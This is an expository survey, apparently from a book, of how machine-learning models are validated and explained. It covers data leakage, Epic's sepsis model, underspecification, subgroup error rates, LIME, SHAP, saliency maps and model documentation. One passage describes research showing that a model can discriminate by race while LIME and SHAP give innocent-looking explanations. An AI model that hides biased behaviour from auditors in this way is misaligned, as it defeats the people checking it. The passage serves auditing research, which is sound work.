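The test on the 105 children is an extreme case of data leakage, in which a model gets information during development that it should not have, making the test easier than real use. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reviews that had found such errors in 329 papers across 17 fields. In one review, 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers had errors. The fields also included satellite imaging, toxicology and software engineering. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers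 in 30 fields.

Leakage can occur when a hospital has several X-rays of each patient and developers split the images at random, because the same person can end up in both the training data and the test set. Suppose this is true of 30% of the test images, and a network has learned to recognise patients but not disease. It gets those 30% right and does no better than chance on the rest, so on a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients it scores 65% instead of 50%. Zech and colleagues avoided this at Mount Sinai and NIH by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

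Developers can also leak information by using the whole dataset to choose which inputs to keep, or by fitting a forecasting model to events that came after the ones it has to predict. They may also include an input that nearly gives away the answer. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure from a patient's medicines will do very well if those include drugs for high blood pressure.

Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the data leakage. To do this, they needed the data and code, or at least an exact account of how the original researchers had split and prepared the data. The finished model's weights would not have helped much, because the mistake was usually in how the model was tested. External validation on data collected later catches many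 of these errors, but not when a model predicts high blood pressure from the drugs used to treat it and the new records list those drugs too.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while reacting to an infection, and early treatment makes survival more likely. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

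In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from the University of Michigan, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At those rates, in 1,000 hospital stays, the model would flag about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, miss the other 47, and flag about 170 patients who did not have sepsis.

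Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which the company said was necessary before real use. The two sides had also measured different things. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI, quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. Billing codes show that a hospital charged for treating sepsis but are a poor guide to when it began, so the model can get credit for a correct prediction even if it raises the alert after doctors have started treatment.

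The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this is much like predicting high blood pressure from blood pressure drugs. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which people can read, and anyone who had seen the list of inputs could have asked about the antibiotics. It was opaque to outsiders mainly because Epic kept it secret. Hospitals could still have tested the model without the formula by comparing its scores with patients' records, both of which they had, before turning on the alerts.

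Later studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions at four health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits:

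| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better everywhere, and this time the study confirmed Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86). But hospitals cannot just copy one another's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Doctors saw the alerts during the study, and this may have influenced whom they tested and treated, and therefore which patients were counted as having sepsis.

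The model ran silently at three hospitals near Boston, so it could not affect care. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.86 there with the usual method, which uses one score per patient: the highest from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. Doctors cannot use the model this way, because they do not know when sepsis will start. When the researchers instead checked throughout the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. If the hospital silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, as many do, the AUC was 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later warnings.

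Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted every prediction over the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local tuning, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Equal scores, different models

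External validation tests one fitted model. If the developers fit it again, they may get another model with the same held-out score that behaves differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a fitting procedure underspecified when it can return many such models (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Breiman had already noticed that models with equal errors can give conflicting explanations. The new concern was that they could also make very different predictions once conditions changed.

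One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people, $I$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Forecasters can estimate only this difference from the early data. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but with the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak, and with the second less than 5%. Which pair a forecaster gets can depend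 on the value of $D$ at which the computer starts its search.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They made 1,000 versions of a genetic score for predicting pressure inside the eye, choosing each time among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All the versions were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health study. Their accuracy varied far more for participants the researchers classed as non-British, and a version's accuracy in the first group barely predicted its accuracy in the second (a correlation of 0.135). The researchers also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers got 75.9% of ordinary test images right, give or take about 0.1 percentage points, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images.

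Underspecification is a different problem from the shortcut at Mount Sinai. When a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, every model fitted to those data should learn it. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, may produce some models that work well in the new setting, but the held-out test cannot show which. Developers can find out by fitting the model several times and running stress tests, which measure how each version behaves under a specific change, such as a new type of camera. They do not have to understand the weights, but they do have to guess which changes will matter. Because the same directions can produce different models, an outside tester who works from them, as DeGrave had to, cannot know which model a hospital is using.

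### Averages that hid groups

A model can also pass a test on the right population and do badly for some of the people in it. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Two collections that developers used to measure such programs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). The researchers put together a more balanced set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified them by skin type and sex. These are the error rates for two of the three companies they tested:

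| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's program had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. On a collection in which 86.2% of people were lighter-skinned, its overall error rate would have been about 2.4% if its error rate for each skin type had stayed the same. There were about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women, so Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 8 points, which is too small to explain their higher error rate. The photographs were politicians' official portraits, which are not typical, so the exact rates may not apply to other pictures.

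Buolamwini and Gebru could not see inside any of the programs, but they only had to submit photographs and count the mistakes. The companies could have done this themselves. Medical researchers now often report results by group, and the differences can still be surprising. In the Boston sepsis study, the AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had the highest rate of sepsis.

### Health cost in place of health need

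Even results for each group do not help if the model predicts the wrong thing. American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Sicker people usually cost more, but the health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so cost understates black patients' need.

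Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of care a year for white patients and $2,000 for black patients, who find it harder to get treatment. A programme accepts anyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a black patient needs five. This can happen even if the software has no data on race and its predictions are exactly right for both groups.

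Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment for extra help, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that black patients' illnesses were less well controlled. This evidence did not depend on counts of diagnoses, which could be misleading because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of them. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

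The software predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, so comparing its accuracy between groups, as had been done with the face programs, would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem because a hospital gave them the scores and the patients' medical records, which let them compare the scores with illness instead of cost. A plain statement of what the software predicted, and why its makers had chosen cost, would have given a buyer reason to make the same comparison. Reading the formula would have been less useful, since every weight in it could have been right for predicting costs. When the researchers fitted new models to the same records, black patients made up nearly twice as large a share of the highest-risk group when the model predicted chronic illness as when it predicted cost.

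## Explanation methods and the dispute over their worth, 2016 to 2026

A hospital that tests a purchased model on its own patients can find out how often the model is wrong, but usually not why. From 2016, computer scientists offered methods that could explain individual predictions from almost any model. The best known are LIME, SHAP and saliency maps.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a simple formula may describe how a model behaves near one case, even if no simple formula describes the whole model. To explain why a program put a message in a certain category, their method, LIME, takes four steps:

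1. It makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. It gives each copy a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few words that matches the model's predictions as well as possible, especially on the closest copies.

The last step minimises

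$$\sum_z e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's prediction for copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the simple formula's prediction, and $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The user chooses $\sigma$, which determines what counts as near. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets 37% of the weight of the original, and one twice as far away gets 2%. The words in the finished formula, with their weights, are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

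Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The program got 94% right on a held-out test. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the program got only 57.3% right. A version fitted without many of these words did worse on the held-out test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). After seeing explanations for a few messages, people with no background in machine learning were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages, even though it had the lower held-out score.

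For another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is encouraging, but snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch. The same students also answered twice, so some may have noticed more on a second look.

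LIME cannot explain every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of patches can account for that label, because the colour is everywhere in the image. The explanations also depend on which copies the computer randomly draws, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

### SHAP

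*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among members who had contributed different amounts.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 10% with neither of two factors, 20% with factor A, 30% with factor B and 60% with both. A patient who has both is 50 points above the starting level. How many of those points are due to A depends on which factor comes first:

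| Order | Points due to A | Points due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so A is worth 20 points and B is worth 30. For any number of factors, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out factor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model knows only the factors in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two factors it is always one half, so A gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20.

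Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only rule under which the credits and the starting level add up to the prediction, an absent factor gets no credit, and a factor's credit never falls when the model changes so that the factor adds more in every combination. The theorem does not define what it means to leave a factor out of a model that needs a value for every input. SHAP fills the gaps with values from a reference group and averages the predictions, so the credits depend on the choice of group. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, this is the same subtraction that lenders used to find reasons for refusing applicants. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant with the two-factor scorecard would get −10 for job tenure and −20 for debts.

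An exact calculation is rarely practical. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data can form about 70 trillion groups, so the software has to take shortcuts. A common one is to treat the inputs as independent. The software may then run the model on a made-up record of a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in the same job, and the output will influence the explanation even though the training data contained no one like that.

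SHAP's credits are also easy to misread as advice. If the patient in the example got rid of factor A, the model's estimate would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, although SHAP credits A with 20.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image matter most to a neural network's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A computer can calculate the gradient for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network's layers, and display the largest values as bright spots.

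These maps are often noisy, and researchers have proposed many refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses the last layer that retains information about position, which gives a coarser map. People have often judged such methods by whether the maps look sensible.

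### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that it was meant to help people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of its alerts are false alarms. The aim was for the analyst to understand the system, know when to trust it and perhaps be able to correct it.

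DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. It funded work on neural networks with more explainable features, on improving interpretable models, and on methods like LIME that treat the model as a black box. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA also wanted experiments in which people did a task with and without explanations, because an explanation that looks good may not help anyone.

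About 12,700 people took part in these experiments. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from 2021 by Turek, who was then running the programme, reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations helped them perform better only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could worsen their performance. Some of the techniques helped developers more directly. One checked whether a network was using the right part of an image and raised accuracy at identifying types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. In another study, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.

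Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which would make them valuable as a safeguard, but the slides give no figures for this. DARPA had dropped its plan for a common set of test problems, so the teams' results are hard to compare. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a paper by one of the teams, reports that reasonable quantitative measures were difficult to develop.

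### Testing the explanations

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

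Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its pattern of positive and negative values became unrelated to the original almost at once, but a viewer could still see the bird in the photograph because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. A doctor who saw neat outlines of the lungs in a map could easily conclude that the network had examined them. Passing the tests rules out only this kind of failure, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

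Adebayo and colleagues were testing for accidental failures, but a company accused of discrimination might want a misleading explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed on several datasets, including COMPAS, that a model can discriminate by race while LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations of it. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) revisited the COMPAS experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that were substantially better at detecting the bias. These could help an auditor with access to the model, but not a regulator or applicant who receives only the company's own explanation.

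Even honest users get conflicting explanations from different methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. An interviewee described a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement about which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

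Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. LIME's weights come from a formula fitted to the model's predictions near one case, while SHAP's credits divide the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction. A lender who had to send an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal would still need to choose between the two methods.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined what a user can learn from the credits that SHAP and integrated gradients assign to a model's inputs. Suppose a model uses only a person's age, and predicts an average risk of 20% for the reference group and 30% for a 45-year-old. SHAP has to credit age with 10 points, because the credits must add up to the difference and age is the only input. The credit is the same whether the predicted risk is rising, falling or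 flat at age 45, so someone who reads "+10" as a sign that getting older increases the risk may be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in general. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who has only the credits cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input has any effect nearby. The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every model the network could represent, so SHAP may still be useful for a particular model, and for linear models most methods give the right answer. But researchers do draw such conclusions from the credits. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to show which entry criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know,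 changing the relevant inputs and running the model many times.

A newer result concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and income tax. One fitting of a model may rely mostly on income and another, just as accurate, mostly on tax. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance must put income first for one and tax first for the other, so it can change when the developers refit the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon effect, which Breiman described 25 years earlier. A lender could avoid the contradiction by reporting the two inputs as tied, which gives up completeness but is probably the most honest answer.

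### Do explanations improve decisions?

An imperfect explanation might still help people decide when to follow a model's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments that seemed to show this and found that the AI had been more accurate than the people in every one. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with help from an AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

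In experiments like this, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their scores. Suppose explanations make people accept advice on yes-or-no questions 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, people gain nine correct answers and lose one. If it is right in only 50, they gain five and lose five.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but showing explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were online workers doing tasks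 that needed little training, so experts might have behaved differently.

Doctors also seem to be misled by faulty models, even when they see explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from nine written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. With a sound model, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when clinicians saw the predictions alone and by 4.4 points when they also saw explanations. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by about 11 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. The explanatory images showed that the model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density, but the clinicians'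 accuracy did not recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Other medical studies find that explanations add little to the benefit of the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when saliency maps were added. The last increase could have been due to chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it could not detect the harm that Jabbour and colleagues found.

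Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which may make the problem worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions and take longer to decide, without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

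*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reported more positive results. It measured how often people followed an AI when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Written explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points when people saw a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice based on each type of input. When the AI was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. There was no measurable fall in how often they corrected its mistakes. Explanations therefore do not always cause over-reliance, but the gain came from people following correct advice more often, so it is not evidence for Turek's report that explanations help people catch errors.

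### Explain, replace or test

People who argue about interpretability often want different things from it. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) lists several aims, including trust, finding causes, knowing whether a model will work in new conditions, gaining useful information and checking that decisions are fair. A method can serve one aim but not another. For example, a counterfactual explanation may show a rejected applicant what would have got her the loan, but it won't show the developer whether the model will stay accurate in a recession.

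People who want to explain existing models usually have developers or expert users in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people know things that are not in the data, so a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to diagnose flu can judge whether they make sense for the patient. LIME treats every model as a black box, so developers can use the most accurate model available and switch to a better one later. Lundberg and Lee accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but argue that a complex model needs a simpler approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the approximation can be poor, and suggest measuring how well it fits and showing users the result.

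In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on separate explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. Such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, she argues, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data on reoffending, so a fairly accurate explanation could attribute a prediction of arrest to the person being black, even if the model does not use race. Rudin's example for saliency maps is a photograph of a dog, for which the map of evidence for a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the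 map of evidence for a flute.

Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can follow from the start. One of the methods, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, another rule is added only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one. It found the best list for the Broward County data in less than a minute. The list was a short set of rules about age, sex and prior offences, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, and if staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of assessments will contain a mistake.

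Rudin admits that interpretable models take more work and expertise to build, and that companies find it hard to make money from a formula anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

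The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defended a third view, that medicine should care more about whether a model works than about how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Many plausible medical theories have also turned out to be false, so a convincing explanation can be a poor reason to trust a treatment. London argued that regulators should require good evidence that a model is accurate for a specific use and restrict it to that use. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), that current methods cannot reliably justify a decision about a single patient. A heat map may highlight part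 of a lung without showing which feature there influenced the model, and doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. They thought explanation methods could help developers examine a model's overall behaviour, but they argued that doctors and patients should rely on thorough validation.

The comparison with drugs sets a standard that few models have met. Before a new drug goes on sale, regulators usually require randomised trials that measure what happens to patients who take it, but most of the models in the medical studies so far had only been compared with existing records. A drug's chemistry is also the same in every hospital, whereas Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. London's argument supports using an opaque model that has passed a good trial, but not one that, like the pneumonia network, has only a good held-out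 score.

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that critics demand more of machines than of people, which gives London's view some support. People accept a judge's reasons for a sentence, such as the seriousness of the crime, without expecting her to describe what happened in her brain when she chose it. Zerilli and colleagues think similar reasons should be enough from a machine.

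The reasons people give are not always accurate either. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, Lipton noted that college admissions officials may credit successful applicants with leadership or originality even though rejected applicants had the same qualities. By Rudin's standard, these would be unfaithful post-hoc explanations.

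This is a good argument against requiring perfect explanations, but there are reasons to treat machines differently. A biased score affects more people than a biased judge, because many counties can buy the same score. Lawyers can question a witness and appeal against a judge's reasoning, but Loomis could not question COMPAS. An investigator can also run a lending model a thousand times on the same applicant with only her sex changed, which is impossible with a loan officer. If society can easily get better evidence about machines, it seems reasonable to ask for it, though that evidence would come from testing the model's behaviour and need not include an account of its reasoning.

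### Is there an accuracy cost?

The answer depends largely on the data. Rudin claims that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, particularly on structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or number of arrests. The re-analysis of the pneumonia patients supports this, as does the comparison between COMPAS and the short list of rules. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data that they could then correct.

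Most of this evidence comes from people who build interpretable models, and some results favour opaque ones. Breiman's random forests made far fewer errors than single decision trees on some structured datasets, though Rudin would object that decades-old tree methods are a weak comparison. Epic's second sepsis model also beat its readable first version, but local tuning could account for much of the improvement. The best way to find out which kind of model works better for a particular use is to build both and compare them on the same patients or applicants, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations to do.

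A single pixel in an image means nothing, and Rudin agrees that neural networks brought large gains with images. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and that show the user which parts they matched. Rudin reports that some forms of interpretability like this need not reduce accuracy. But the user can't follow how the network measures the resemblance. Two X-rays might match because they show the same disease or because they came from the same scanner. No interpretable alternative has ability comparable to that of general-purpose language models, so researchers are trying to trace the computations inside these models instead.

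### Do explanations find errors that tests miss?

LIME revealed a fault in the newsgroup program that the held-out test had missed. The test on web pages would have exposed it too, but LIME was quicker and pointed to the cause. Explanations can add more when the outside data have the same fault. A test at another hospital would probably not have revealed the asthma problem, because doctors there would also have treated asthmatics aggressively, but anyone could see it in a readable model. Explaining the software that chose patients for extra care, however, would have revealed little, because the fault lay in the choice to predict cost.

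These examples do not show how often explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training image classifiers to use planted shortcuts. Post-hoc methods could help confirm a shortcut users already knew about, but were ineffective when users did not know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see on a map, such as a slight blur in the background. The methods also sometimes suggested that a model was using a shortcut when it was not.

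Interpretable models did better in the pneumonia study, where the curves exposed patterns nobody had been looking for. But people do not always notice errors in a model they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help, and showed some of them its formula. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting what the model would estimate, but worse at spotting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, apparently because the formula gave them too much to attend to.

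## Written records for datasets and models, 2018 to 2026

A few lines about where the images came from, or what a score predicted, could have exposed the flaws in the COVID-19 detectors and the patient-selection software. Developers seldom wrote this information down, and few people expected them to. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, observed that machine learning had no standard process for documenting a dataset. In electronics, by contrast, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

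### How datasets lost their history

Researchers compare methods by trying them on the same public datasets, so a dataset that one team made for one purpose can end up in hundreds of unrelated projects. Most people who download it never speak to the team that made it. Web scraping made this worse, because a program can gather millions of images or pages that nobody looks at.

In 2006, a team at MIT took more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and had a program search the web for images of each. The result was a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Other researchers drew on it for CIFAR-10, which became one of the most widely used tests of image classifiers. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the nouns included racist slurs, with images filed under them, and the team withdrew the collection. The team said it had copied the nouns automatically,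 and that the images were too numerous and too small (32 pixels wide) for people to check reliably. It had described its method in an article but had not checked the contents. Datasheets include a question about offensive material, which the team could not have answered without reading its list of nouns.

### Four kinds of record

In 2018, the same year as Gebru and colleagues' proposal, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), and a group at IBM proposed FactSheets, based on the declarations manufacturers sign to confirm that a product meets a standard.

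| Record | What it covers | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Who made it, for whom and why? How did they get the data? Did the people in it know? What should nobody use it for? |
| Data statement | A collection of text or speech | Which variety of the language is it? Who were the speakers or writers, and who labelled their words? |
| Model card | A trained model | What is it for? On which data did its developers test it? How accurate is it for each group? |
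| FactSheet | An AI service, which may combine several models | How did the supplier test the whole service? How does it protect the service from attack, and notice when accuracy declines? |

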